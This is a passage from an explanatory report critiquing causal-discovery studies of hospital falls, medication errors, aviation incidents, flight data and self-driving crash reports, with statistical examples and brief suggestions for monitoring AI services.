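Some of the figures also rest on very little data. The paper reports that the probability of low blood pressure falls by 94.4%, to 0.003, when consciousness is normal. There were no such cases among the 83 reports, so the 0.003 comes entirely from the imaginary quarter-report. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.003, presumably because resampling can't produce a case that the original reports don't contain. But zero cases in 83 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

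Chance probably doesn't explain most of these associations. If sedation and unassisted exits were unrelated, all four sedation reports would mention an unassisted exit only about once in 13,000 times. The link between bed rails and instruction after surgery is weaker. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one of every 200 unrelated pairs, so we would expect about one among the 231 pairs that 22 factors make, even if none were related.

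### Causes or codes?

The arrow from altered consciousness to low blood pressure is the best candidate for a causal relationship, but it probably points the wrong way. A drug that lowers blood pressure can make a patient faint on standing up. Wang and colleagues mention this mechanism and say that the arrow's direction doesn't have to match the order of events. Timed blood pressure readings could show whether each patient's blood pressure fell first.

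The wording of the codes is a simpler explanation for the night-time arrow. One code is "using sedative-hypnotic drugs and using the toilet at night". The other is "getting out of bed without assistance after using sedative-hypnotic and analgesic drugs". Both include sedatives, and a patient has to get out of bed to reach the toilet. A report that fits the first code will usually come close to fitting the second, so four out of four isn't surprising.

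Codes can also exclude each other. No report of an absent caregiver was also coded as late assistance, even though a caregiver who isn't there can't assist in time. Nurses or coders most likely treated the two as alternatives and chose whichever fitted better. Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that delays happen mostly when caregivers are present but busy. That may be true, but a coding habit would produce the same pattern. Checking on patients before a busy period is probably sensible either way.

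The two researchers agreed well on the codes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.787 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But two people who share a habit of choosing one code or the other, even when both apply, would also agree, so the kappa can't rule out that habit. A better check would be to code some of the reports again, with instructions to judge each factor separately and mark all that apply.

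### What happens when every patient fell

Studying only failures can produce negative associations even when the coding is perfect, as with the two coins. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, misused bed rails and altered consciousness each affect 10%, independently of each other. Either one always causes a fall, and nothing else does.

| | Altered consciousness | Normal consciousness |
|---|---|---|
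| Misused rails | 10 (all fall) | 90 (all fall) |
| Correct rails | 90 (all fall) | 810 (none fall) |

In a file of the 190 falls, 100 (53%) would involve misused rails. Among the 100 falls with altered consciousness, only 10 (10%) involve misused rails, so knowing that one cause is present makes the other less likely. Among the 90 falls with normal consciousness, all involve misused rails, because each fall must have had at least one of the two causes.

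In the hospital's reports, misused rails appear in 5% of falls with altered consciousness and 46% of the others, which has the same shape.

Real dangers only raise the risk of a fall, and then the effect of selection depends on how the risks combine. A convenient measure of association is the odds ratio: the number of cases with both factors times the number with neither, divided by the product of the two numbers with exactly one. It is 1 when the factors are unrelated, and below 1 when they tend to avoid each other. If $r_{11}$ is the risk of falling with both factors, $r_{00}$ the risk with neither, and $r_{10}$ and $r_{01}$ the risks with one, then

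$$\text{odds ratio among falls}=\text{odds ratio among all patients}\times\frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}.$$

Suppose the risk is 1% with neither factor and 5% with either one alone. If the two risks add, patients with both have a 9% risk, and the last fraction is (9 × 1)/(5 × 5) = 0.36. Two unrelated factors will then seem to occur together less often than chance would predict. If the risks multiply, patients with both have a 25% risk, the fraction is 1, and selection doesn't change the odds ratio. If patients with both have a 50% risk, the fraction is 2, and unrelated factors will seem to occur together more often than chance would predict. Selection can also hide a real relationship. If the risks add, two factors with an odds ratio of about 2.8 among patients would look unrelated among falls.

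Selection could therefore account for any of the five arrows, positive or negative, and the 102 reports can't rule it out. Data on patients who did not fall would help, but the hospital's coding scheme can't be applied to them because it gives a factor a 1 only if it contributed to the fall. Staff would instead have to record conditions, such as whether the rails were up, for a sample of all patients. These records would also show how common each condition is on the wards. Without that exposure data, we can't tell whether altered consciousness, which appears in 19% of the falls, is unusually common among them.

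Recording conditions would also remove a bias that looks very similar. A nurse who has found one good explanation for a fall may not write down a second. If staff recorded the rails' position after every fall, whether or not they thought it mattered, any negative association that remained could not be due to this habit.

### Where the arrowheads came from

Even if all five links were causal, the data would not determine their directions. Altered consciousness, low blood pressure, bed rails and instruction form a chain without a collider, and the other two links are separate. The chain's arrows can lead outward from any of its four factors, and each separate link can point either way, so 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 graphs fit the data equally well.

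The original ten-arrow graph contained one collider. According to the published list of connections, arrows from both altered consciousness and "older adult patients using the toilet alone" pointed to low blood pressure. That would fix the direction of one of the five arrows, but only five reports mention low blood pressure, and the collider's second arrow appeared in fewer than 10% of the resamples.

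The same directions may have kept coming up in most resamples because of the order of the columns in the table. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) shows how hill-climbing programs can use this order to settle ties between an arrow's two possible directions. The first arrow is always a tie, and on one standard test network the first eight arrows all were. Resampling changes the reports but not the order of the columns, so such a program breaks a tie the same way each time, and the result looks like agreement.

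These arbitrary choices can also cause real mistakes later in the search. Kitson and Constantinou generated data from 16 known networks and put the columns in the best possible order, then the worst. They compared equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, so a harmless reversal didn't count as an error. With between 1,000 and a million rows, the F1 score averaged 0.41 higher with the best order than with the worst, while a hundred times more data raised it by 0.16. With 10 to 1,000 rows, the amount of data mattered more than the order (0.36 compared with 0.17).

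Wang and colleagues used different software from Kitson and Constantinou, so the size of the effect on their graph is uncertain. Anyone with the data could measure it in an afternoon by shuffling the columns and rerunning the search. Part of the problem is even easier to fix, by forbidding arrows that point backwards in time. Instruction after surgery normally comes before anyone misuses the bed rails on the night of the fall, so this rule would have reversed or removed the arrow from rails to instruction.

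### Too many graphs, too few reports

There are about $10^{87}$ possible causal graphs with 22 variables, and more than $10^{45}$ even if each variable has at most three arrows into it. Hill-climbing will score only a tiny fraction of these, and with only 102 reports, many very different graphs will have nearly the same score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other structures might fit about as well.

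Rare factors make this worse. With 102 reports, BIC's penalty for a simple arrow is only ½ log 102, or about 2.3. Now suppose that two factors each appear in a single report, and it happens to be the same one. An arrow between them improves the fit by

$$\log 102+101\log\tfrac{102}{101}\approx 5.6,$$

which is more than enough to pay the penalty. The search would add an arrow because of one patient.

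Resampling is a reasonable defence against flukes like this, since any given report is missing from about a third of resamples. Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, found that it removes many false lines. With about 100 cases from sparse simulated graphs of 20 variables, more than 80% of the lines that survived resampling were real. Without resampling, the algorithm needed about 1,000 cases to do as well.

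The ordinary bootstrap has a flaw, however. If a resample contains the same report three times, the search treats it as three separate falls. Steck and Jaakkola (2003), in *Bias-Corrected Bootstrap and Model Uncertainty*, showed that this can severely bias the learned graphs towards too many connections. Banerjee and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{2},$$

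where $w_i$ is the number of times that case i appears in the resample. A resample of 102 reports is worth about 51. Using 102 in the BIC formula anyway has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty for extra arrows. Banerjee and colleagues got better results by correcting the sample size, or by drawing 90% of the cases without repeats and doubling the penalty.

Wang and colleagues don't mention a correction. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the five arrows they kept were far more frequent than the rest. Still, 22 factors allow 462 possible arrows, so a resampled graph could contain quite a few false ones even if each appeared in less than 10% of the graphs.

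### What a stable arrow is worth

The most stable arrow has a frequency of 0.815. This can be interpreted as an 81.5% chance that the arrow is real only if the frequencies are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of arrows with a frequency near 0.8 are real.

*Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (Kummerfeld and Rix, 2019) tested this with 100 to 1,000 simulated cases. Bootstrap frequencies were well calibrated when the variables were continuous and the relationships linear. The study also used two expert-built medical models whose variables are categories, as in incident reports. The frequencies were very well calibrated for one and poorly calibrated for the other. For a model of liver disease with 123 arrows, the learned graphs contained 90 to 130 errors. Most were missing arrows, and the arrows the algorithm did find were usually right.

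In a clean simulation, a link that recurs across resamples probably deserves some trust. But Kummerfeld and Rix drew their cases at random from a complete model, with no hidden common causes, no overlapping codes, and no rule that only failures are recorded. Each of these problems would affect every resample of the hospital's reports in the same way. No original report mentions both an absent caregiver and late assistance, so no resample can contain one that does. The stability of the arrow between them mostly confirms a pattern that was already visible in the counts.

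Wang and colleagues checked that their frequencies barely changed after 200 resamples, which means they had estimated the frequencies accurately. But even an unlimited number of resamples doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, as Jabbari, Naeini and Cooper point out in *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* (2017). They propose adjusting the frequencies with a small, unbiased sample of relationships for which the truth is known. A cloud engineer can get such a sample by injecting faults, but a hospital would need randomised trials of some of its own suspected causes.

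### No safe number of reports

A national database with a million falls would help with flukes and rare factors. But *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves that if there may be hidden common causes, no number of reports is large enough to guarantee even an approximately right answer.

Their argument builds on cancelling influences like those in the autoscaler example. Let X be a suspected cause, Y its possible effect, and Z a hidden common cause, each scaled to have a variance of 1. If X affects Y with strength b, and Z affects X and Y with strengths a and c, then the correlation between X and Y is

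$$b+ac.$$

With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is exactly zero, although X has a large effect on Y. The faithfulness assumption rules out this exact cancellation but still allows c = −0.75, which gives a correlation of 0.045. A sample of 102 cases is too small to distinguish that from zero, and doing so reliably would take about 4,000. If c is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009 and the number needed rises to about 100,000. For any sample size, there are values of c other than −0.8 that make the correlation too small to detect, even though the effect of X on Y is large.

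Algorithms such as PC and FCI are pointwise consistent, which means that for any true causal model that satisfies their assumptions, they will give the right answer once there are enough data. But how much data is enough depends on the true model, which the researcher doesn't know. A uniformly consistent method would have a single sample size that was enough for every possible model, and Robins and colleagues prove that no such method exists. Their proof also covers Bayesian methods and scores like BIC, and they show that the same problem affects the direction of arrows even when there are no hidden common causes.

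This is a worst-case result, and researchers disagree about how worrying it is. As the data grow, only cases ever closer to an exact cancellation cause trouble, so someone who considers near-cancellations very unlikely can mostly ignore them. Spirtes and Scheines, two of the original proponents of these algorithms, helped prove the result. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) later gave a way to avoid the problem, but it requires a further assumption that roughly rules out near-cancellations among three mutually connected variables.

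One can calculate how likely near-cancellations are. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random graphs with linear relationships and drew the strength of every arrow at random between −1 and 1. They then looked for real dependencies too weak to detect, where the correlation between two variables, possibly with others held fixed, was smaller than some threshold λ. For n cases, the relevant threshold is around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.1 for the 102 bed falls.

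In graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, the share with at least one such hidden dependency was:

| Threshold λ | Roughly equivalent number of cases | Share of graphs with an undetectable dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70% |

The problem gets worse with more variables and connections. Uhler and colleagues prove that even for a tree, a branching graph with the fewest opportunities for cancellation, the share is at least $1-(1-\lambda)^{p-1}$, where p is the number of variables. With 22 variables and a λ of 0.1, this lower bound is 89%.

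These figures make the problem look worse than it is. One undetectable dependency can make an algorithm miss or misdirect an arrow, but the rest of the graph may still be correct, and PC doesn't use every dependency that the calculation counts. Strong effects also help a great deal in trees, though hardly at all in dense graphs. The theory assumes normally distributed variables, but the bed-fall factors are coded yes or no, so the figures are only a rough guide.

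Both papers suggest that some kinds of information help more than additional reports. In a three-variable example, Uhler and colleagues show that cancellation is no longer a problem if the time order is known and there are no hidden causes, because the researcher then only needs to test each arrow by itself. Robins and colleagues note that their result does not apply to randomised experiments. A hospital that assigned extra bedside rounds to some wards at random could learn whether the rounds prevent falls without drawing a graph.

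### Good predictions from the wrong arrows

Unlike hospital studies restricted to failures, *Adoption of a Data‐Driven Bayesian Belief Network Investigating Organizational Factors* (Simsekler and Qazi, 2020) covered hospitals with few errors as well as many. It used 413 hospital-level records from a staff survey by Britain's National Health Service. Each record had scores for eight aspects of working life, such as teamwork, health and well-being, and freedom from bullying. The outcome was the percentage of staff who reported errors or near misses that could have harmed patients.

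Simsekler and Qazi divided each variable into three bands and learned a graph with PC and with two score-based algorithms. The three graphs differed, so they compared how well each predicted a hospital's error band. PC's graph was right for 78.0% of the records and the other two for 74.1%, so they continued with PC. They concluded that well-being and bullying were the leading factors driving errors.

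The 78% is only slightly better than the score a program would probably have got by always guessing "middle". About 13% of the records were in the high-error band, and because the error rates were roughly symmetrical around their average, the low band probably contained about as many. That leaves about 74% in the middle band, so always guessing "middle" would have done as well as two of the algorithms. PC's advantage amounts to 16 records out of 413.

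Even a much higher accuracy wouldn't show that the arrows were right. In an imaginary group of 100 hospitals, half have a lot of bullying. Errors are common in 40 of the 50 hospitals with bullying and in 10 of the 50 without it. Predicting errors from bullying is then right 80% of the time, whether bullying causes errors, frequent errors lead to blame and bullying, or a shortage of staff causes both. But if the hospitals ended the bullying, the share with frequent errors should fall from 50% to 20% under the first explanation and stay at 50% under the other two.

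The test has some use, because a graph that predicts badly has probably missed something. But unhappiness at work is an obvious candidate for a hidden common cause in this survey. The same employees answered the questions about bullying and errors, and those who are unhappy may be more willing to report both.

### Editing the graph until it makes sense

Researchers can also use their own knowledge to correct a graph. For *Events related to medication errors and related factors involving nurses' behavior*, Sugimura and Ogasawara (2024) started with 5,313 incident reports from a Japanese national database. They selected 119 that concerned medication, involved nurses, and described the circumstances in enough detail. They extracted ten types of error and 24 possible factors from these reports, then ran a greedy search.

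Some of the arrows made no sense, so Sugimura and Ogasawara gave the program a list of forbidden ones. Ruling out impossible effects is good practice, since a medication error can't change how many years a nurse has worked on a ward. But they kept adding to the list and rerunning the search until the relationships matched the causes and time order they expected, so the graph's agreement with expert opinion is not evidence that either is right. They could have kept some independent evidence by fixing the list before the first run, or by testing the final graph on reports they hadn't used.

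The "five rights" are a standard check that a nurse has the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. When Sugimura and Ogasawara set the probability of skipping this check to zero, their model's estimate for wrong-patient errors fell from 21.5% to 4.4%. Much of that drop may come from the definitions, as with the sedatives and the toilet trips. A nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient has almost by definition failed to confirm the right patient. The researchers also identified factors by asking what the nurse should have done to prevent the incident, so a missed check was likely to be counted as a cause.

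Other parts of the graph depend on very few cases. Two of the 119 reports involved a wrong route, four involved wrong timing, and four involved a failure to stop a medication. Sugimura and Ogasawara warn that such rare errors may have distorted the model, and base their advice on the common ones.

The percentages they present as estimates of what better training could achieve are shares of error reports, not of doses. The model's data don't include the times when a nurse skipped the check and gave the drug to the right patient anyway. If that happens thousands of times for each mistake, skipping the check is much less dangerous than it appears from the reports. To find out how many errors the check prevents, a hospital would have to count doses given with it and without it.

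## Aviation incident reports, accident investigations and flight data

Hospitals rarely record what happens when a patient doesn't fall, but airlines record nearly every flight. Equipment on board stores speed, height, engine power and many other measurements, and airlines download them whether or not anything went wrong. US aviation also has a confidential system for voluntary incident reports and an independent agency that investigates accidents. These sources differ in which events they contain and in who decides on the causes:

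| Record | What gets in | Who names the causes | Uneventful flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Incidents that someone chose to report | The person reporting | None |
| Accident investigations | Accidents and some serious incidents | Professional investigators | None |
| Flight data | Every flight by an equipped aircraft | Nobody | Almost all of the file |

### Voluntary reports

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others who were involved in an incident or saw one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but doesn't run it. The FAA asked NASA to act as a third party because incident data were sensitive. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details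 from the reports. The FAA's *Business Rules* bar the agency from using a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime, both of which the system excludes.

This protection brings in information that no instrument records, such as a pilot's confusion about an instruction. But a cause in ASRS is usually a witness's opinion. *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014) points out that the causes are in the free text, where the reporter describes what they think went wrong.

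The managers of ASRS warn users not to judge how common a problem is by the number of reports. Suppose that in one year aircraft stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times and fatigue causes 2,000 lapses. Crews report half of the altitude cases, because they want protection from a penalty, but only a tenth of the lapses. ASRS then receives 500 reports of the rarer problem and 200 of the more common one. Dividing by the number of flights doesn't correct this, because nobody knows what share of each problem crews report. The reports are then filtered again, and fewer than 20% of those submitted enter the database.

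The encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people often treat the data as statistically valid anyway. A National Academies report on aviation surveys explains that estimating a rate requires a sample chosen by a known random procedure. NASA's own *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes incident reports as a complement to statistical and monitoring data.

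Researchers have run causal discovery on the coded fields of ASRS reports, such as weather, phase of flight and failed component, and used the resulting graphs to invent plausible accidents for safety analysts to consider. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with asking a language model to invent the accidents. Each invented accident was scored by how closely its factors matched those of the most similar real report in a held-out set. The best language-model setup was statistically indistinguishable from causal discovery. However, the score measures resemblance to real reports, so a method can do well by combining factors that often occur together, without identifying which caused which.

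In an example record in the same paper, the coded fields describe an aircraft climbing with a failed flight control computer, while the narrative describes a wing-slat warning as the crew prepared to land. The mismatch may be an error in the paper rather than in the database, but an algorithm that reads only the coded fields couldn't detect it.

### Accident investigations

Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can examine wreckage, read the recorders and test parts, so their findings about a single accident are much stronger evidence than a reporter's opinion. But most of the files contain little data for an algorithm to use. According to *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023), a report in the board's database is typically one or two pages long and gives the probable cause and contributing factors in a sentence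 or two. Reports on private and other small-scale flying are often a single paragraph. *A new approach to modeling aviation accidents* adds that two investigators may code the same accident differently, or omit codes that apply.

Zhang and Mahadevan (2021), in *Bayesian network modeling of accident investigation reports for aviation safety assessment*, built a causal graph from National Transportation Safety Board reports on passenger airline accidents between 1982 and 2006. They drew a diagram of each accident from the recorded sequence of events, then merged the diagrams into one network without using a discovery algorithm. Every arrow therefore comes from the investigation of a particular accident. They estimated the probabilities of initiating events from the accident records and the number of departures. The probabilities of combinations of events are harder to estimate, so they used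 a formula fitted to the data on single events. They demonstrated the network on several accident cases, which is too few to test its probabilities.

Departure counts measure exposure, but they don't show how often the same initiating event ends harmlessly. Suppose that aircraft hit birds on one flight in 10,000, and that one bird strike in 1,000 leads to an accident. The accident file then contains one bird strike for every ten million departures. An analyst with only the accident file and the departure count would think bird strikes were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more dangerous than they are. The two errors cancel in the accident rate, so the network would predict the right number of accidents but be badly wrong about how often a bird strike leads to one.

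Yue, Li and Han (2021), in *Aviation Accident Causation Analysis Based on Complex Network Theory*, also started from investigators' accounts. They coded 257 of them into 45 factors and nine types of accident. Their data include no harmless cases either.

### Flight data

Airlines' analysis of routine flights became prominent in the 1990s, according to *Event Limits* (Darby, 2013). An Airbus A320 records more than 2,200 parameters. Software usually checks them against limits set by experts, but *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* (Oehling and Barry) points out that this can't detect a kind of event for which nobody has set a limit.

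Even a large airline has too few accidents to use as an outcome, so researchers choose a measure of risk instead. Calle-Alonso, Pérez and Ayra (2019), in *A Bayesian-Network-based Approach to Risk Analysis in Runway Excursions*, studied 266 landings by one type of aircraft on three runways. Their outcome was the length of runway left when the aircraft had slowed to 80 knots, and they counted less than 2,500 feet as risky. The other eight variables included height and excess speed at the start of the runway, wind, the autobrake setting, and how long the pilot used full reverse thrust. They tried six learning algorithms and kept the one that predicted best. They don't mention fixing any arrows in advance, but aviation experts checked afterwards that the connections made sense.

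The chosen algorithm had an accuracy of 78%, apparently for the choice between risky and safe. On average, 3,602 feet of runway remained, with a standard deviation of 540. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of landings at least 1,102 feet below the average can't exceed

$$\frac{540^2}{540^2+1102^2}\approx 0.19.$$

Always guessing "safe" would therefore have been right at least 80% of the time.

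The network also contradicts the data it came from. In an unstabilised approach, the aircraft is off its path, at the wrong speed or otherwise badly set up to land. Only six of the landings followed one:

| Unstabilised approaches | Runway A | Runway B | Runway C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 1.9% (2 of 104) | 1.3% (1 of 80) | 3.7% (3 of 82) |
| In the network | 3.95% | 2.19% | 1.14% |

Runway C had the highest share in the data but the lowest in the network. Calle-Alonso and colleagues used the network's figures to argue that runway A was the riskiest.

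For landings more than 9 knots too fast, the network gives the same probability, 15.05%, that less than 2,500 feet of runway remained and that more than 4,500 feet did. This probably reflects a lack of data. The five most influential variables have 1,350 possible combinations, far more than the number of landings. Where the algorithm has no cases, it assigns each of the six bands of remaining runway an equal probability of 16.7%. Calle-Alonso and colleagues nevertheless conclude that excess speed is one of the main dangers and that tailwind is one of the least. In the raw data, however, tailwind correlates more strongly with a shortage of runway than the other four quantities they measured.

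Better statistics wouldn't remove every problem. Longer reverse thrust was associated with less remaining runway, but this hardly shows that reverse thrust is dangerous, because a pilot who touches down late will see the end of the runway approaching and use reverse thrust for longer. The touchdown point is then a confounder missing from the data. Calle-Alonso and colleagues list it among the variables they would like to add.

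Barry (2021), in *Estimating runway veer-off risk using a Bayesian network with flight data*, used data from 310,448 flights, all by A320-series aircraft. Even that much data didn't settle which graph to use. Two learning algorithms did about equally well in cross-validation, so Barry chose between them by subjective analysis. An earlier thesis, Barry (2019), *Using flight data in Bayesian networks and other methods*, compared a network drawn from accident investigations, a network learned from flight data, and a learned network adapted to include causal knowledge from accidents. Barry preferred the adapted network because it was more convenient to use, which is a good reason for an airline to choose it but not evidence that its arrows are right.

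*Causal modeling and risk assessment of runway excursion events* (2026) is the most direct recent use of causal discovery on flight data, covering 1,345 Boeing 737-700 flights. A prediction model selected the variables, and LiNGAM then drew causal arrows between successive exceedances (measurements beyond their limits). The main triggers included excessive height near touchdown and late use of reverse thrust. The findings were stable under resampling and added noise, but so were some doubtful arrows in the hospital study.

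One of its predictions looks too large. Raising the share of landings with a normal bank and touchdown distance by 1.5%, and cutting the share of a poorer kind by 1%, is predicted to lower the probability of a severely long landing from 11.7% to 10.0%. If these are shares of all landings, changing 1.5% of them can lower that probability by at most 1.5 percentage points, even if all of those landings would otherwise have been severely long. The predicted drop is 1.7 points. The percentages may refer to something else, but an airline would need to know what they refer to before using the prediction to retrain pilots.

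Some other studies use causal language for weaker results. The "causal analysis" in *Automated Anomaly Detection and Causal Analysis for Civil Aviation Using QAR Data* (2025) measures how much each variable contributed to a model's classification. *Mapping real flight data to weighted directed networks* draws a network from 57 association rules found in 2,342 landings, and weights it by lift:

$$\text{lift}(A,B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

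Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so lift can't show which way an arrow should point.

Causal discovery has done somewhat better on engines. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines wearing out. A version of PC found 18 links between sensor readings, and Greedy Equivalence Search found 12 of the same links. Engineering knowledge supported most of the links, but neither algorithm could determine their direction. LiNGAM and three other methods gave no useful results. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) repeated discovery 200 times on the same dataset, each time with a random 80% of the engines, and still needed expert knowledge to determine the direction of a link between two sensors.

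### Coding human error

Flight data can show that a pilot landed too fast but not that the airline had given the pilot too little training. Safety analysts often code such causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has 19 categories on four levels:

- Unsafe acts are errors and rule violations by the people operating the aircraft.
- Preconditions are circumstances that make unsafe acts more likely, such as fatigue, bad weather or poor communication in the crew.
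- Unsafe supervision includes inadequate oversight and assigning a crew to a flight it isn't ready for.
- Organisational influences include staffing, budgets and the company's attitude to safety.

These four levels are part of the coding scheme, so finding codes on all of them in a report doesn't show that one caused another. An analyst could easily misread the levels as a causal graph, with arrows running from the organisation down to the unsafe act.

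The largest of the reliability studies here is Ergai's *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013), in which 125 coders classified 95 causal factors from real reports. Agreement was acceptable overall, and better for the four levels than for the 19 categories. It fell below the required threshold for five categories: skill-based errors, decision errors, and three of the four categories of unsafe supervision (inadequate supervision, inappropriately planned operations, and supervisory violations).

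In the journal version, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues explain that the coders attended two-day training workshops and then classified causal factors that someone had already extracted. This was easier than coding an accident from scratch, where two people reading the whole report may also disagree about which factors are in it.

In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips tested this harder task by having 22 military officers use a US military version of HFACS to code an interview about one incident. The mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.75, and the officers agreed strongly about which factors had not contributed. Agreement about absent factors is easy to get when a scheme has many codes and an incident involves only a few. In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed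 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most of them, with better results after more training. Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS, so an independent review would be more reassuring.

### What disagreement does to a graph

Random coding errors weaken real associations and can also create false arrows. Suppose poor staffing leads to skill-based errors only through inadequate supervision. Half of the incidents involve poor staffing. Supervision is inadequate in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Skill-based errors occur in 80% of incidents with inadequate supervision and 20% of the others.

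Now suppose that coders record supervision wrongly 10% of the time, at random. Two such coders would agree on 82% of incidents, for a kappa of

$$\frac{0.82-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.64,$$

which many researchers would accept. The table shows the share of incidents with a skill-based error:

| Supervision, as coded | Coding | Poor staffing | Adequate staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Perfect | 80% | 80% |
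| Inadequate | 10% wrong | 78% | 62% |
| Adequate | Perfect | 20% | 20% |
| Adequate | 10% wrong | 38% | 22% |

If the incidents are coded perfectly, staffing doesn't help predict errors once we know the supervision, so PC correctly deletes the line between staffing and errors. If 10% of the codes are wrong, staffing still helps predict errors, because it gives extra information about what the supervision was really like. PC will then keep a false line whenever its test detects this leftover dependence. With 400 incidents, a standard test would detect it about four times in five, and with more incidents it would do so almost every time.

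The weak categories that Ergai found concern supervision, which lies between the organisation and the crew. Errors in coding supervision will therefore tend to produce false arrows directly from one to the other.

Coders who differ in thoroughness cause another problem. If one investigator records supervision problems and organisational problems in 40% of cases each, and another records each in only 10%, the two codes will be associated in the combined file even if they are unrelated within each investigator's cases, because the investigator is a confounder. With equal numbers of cases from each investigator, the odds ratio is about 1.8.

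This is easy to fix if the database records who coded each case, because an algorithm can then include the coder as a variable. Random errors are harder to fix. If two people code a sample independently, an analyst can see how often they disagree, but not who is right. If their errors are independent, the analyst can estimate the error rates and correct for them.

Common codes are still useful because reconciling records afterwards takes a lot of work. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combined 128 source codes in one cross-national accident dataset and removed duplicates. But the people who assigned two codes with the same name may have used different standards.

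### What could carry over to AI

Barry could pool data from 310,448 flights because one A320 handles much like another and the design stays in service for decades. In the Claude Code case, by contrast, the product went through five configurations in 47 days, and the longest lasted 22 days.

Suppose an AI service handles five million requests a day and one request in ten million leads to a serious incident. A version that lasts 22 days will produce about 11 incidents, far too few for causal discovery. Combining ten such versions gives 110 incidents, but this helps only if incidents have the same causes in each version. If long conversations cause incidents in half of the versions and a software change prevents this in the others, the combined data will show a moderate effect that is wrong for all ten.

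Routine monitoring probably transfers best. The same version would also handle about 110 million uneventful requests, many more cases than Barry had. Engineers could follow the runway studies and use a more common warning sign as the outcome, such as an agent attempting an action that a safety check blocks. After each release, they would have to test whether that sign still predicts harm, since an update could make blocked actions rarer without making the agent safer.

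Frequent releases of AI systems can provide causal evidence that aviation mostly lacks. Each release is an intervention with a known date, and developers can measure the effect of each change if they release it separately to randomly chosen users.

Protected reporting is worth copying for AI, but the incentives differ. A pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong and may have a licence to lose, so protection from a penalty is a benefit. An AI user faces no such penalty but may not notice a wrong answer. The developer's employees are more like pilots, because they may know about a failure and worry about their jobs. An independent body could receive their reports in confidence, as NASA does with pilots' reports. These reports would help investigators find hazards they hadn't thought to measure, but, as with ASRS, the number of reports wouldn't reliably show how often failures happen.

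Independent investigators of AI failures could sometimes do more than the NTSB can by rerunning the failed system with one thing changed. The developer would have to keep the exact model, instructions, settings and data that the system used. Although investigators can often examine another aircraft of the same type years later, an AI developer may have replaced the version involved before the investigation begins.

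## Self-driving car crashes

Self-driving cars probably have the most systematic official failure records of any AI system in public use. Companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and California collects its own reports. But unlike an airline's flight data, these records contain very little about uneventful trips.

### Federal crash reports

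NHTSA's rule, the Standing General Order, dates from June 2021 and covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, like the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, like Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These are the current thresholds, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026):

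| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

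Before June 16, 2025, companies had to report any physical contact with an automated car. Under the new rule for minor damage, a two-car crash that causes $500 of damage usually enters the data only if the self-driving car hit the other car. This suits NHTSA, which is looking for defects and doesn't need thousands of reports about self-driving cars that other drivers bumped at red lights. But it would also lead an algorithm to link hitting another car with low damage, even if the two were unrelated on the road.

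The raw number of reports is misleading too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had reported every Cruise crash. About a quarter of the incidents happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes. The researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes up to June 2025. NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,704 involving driver assistance.

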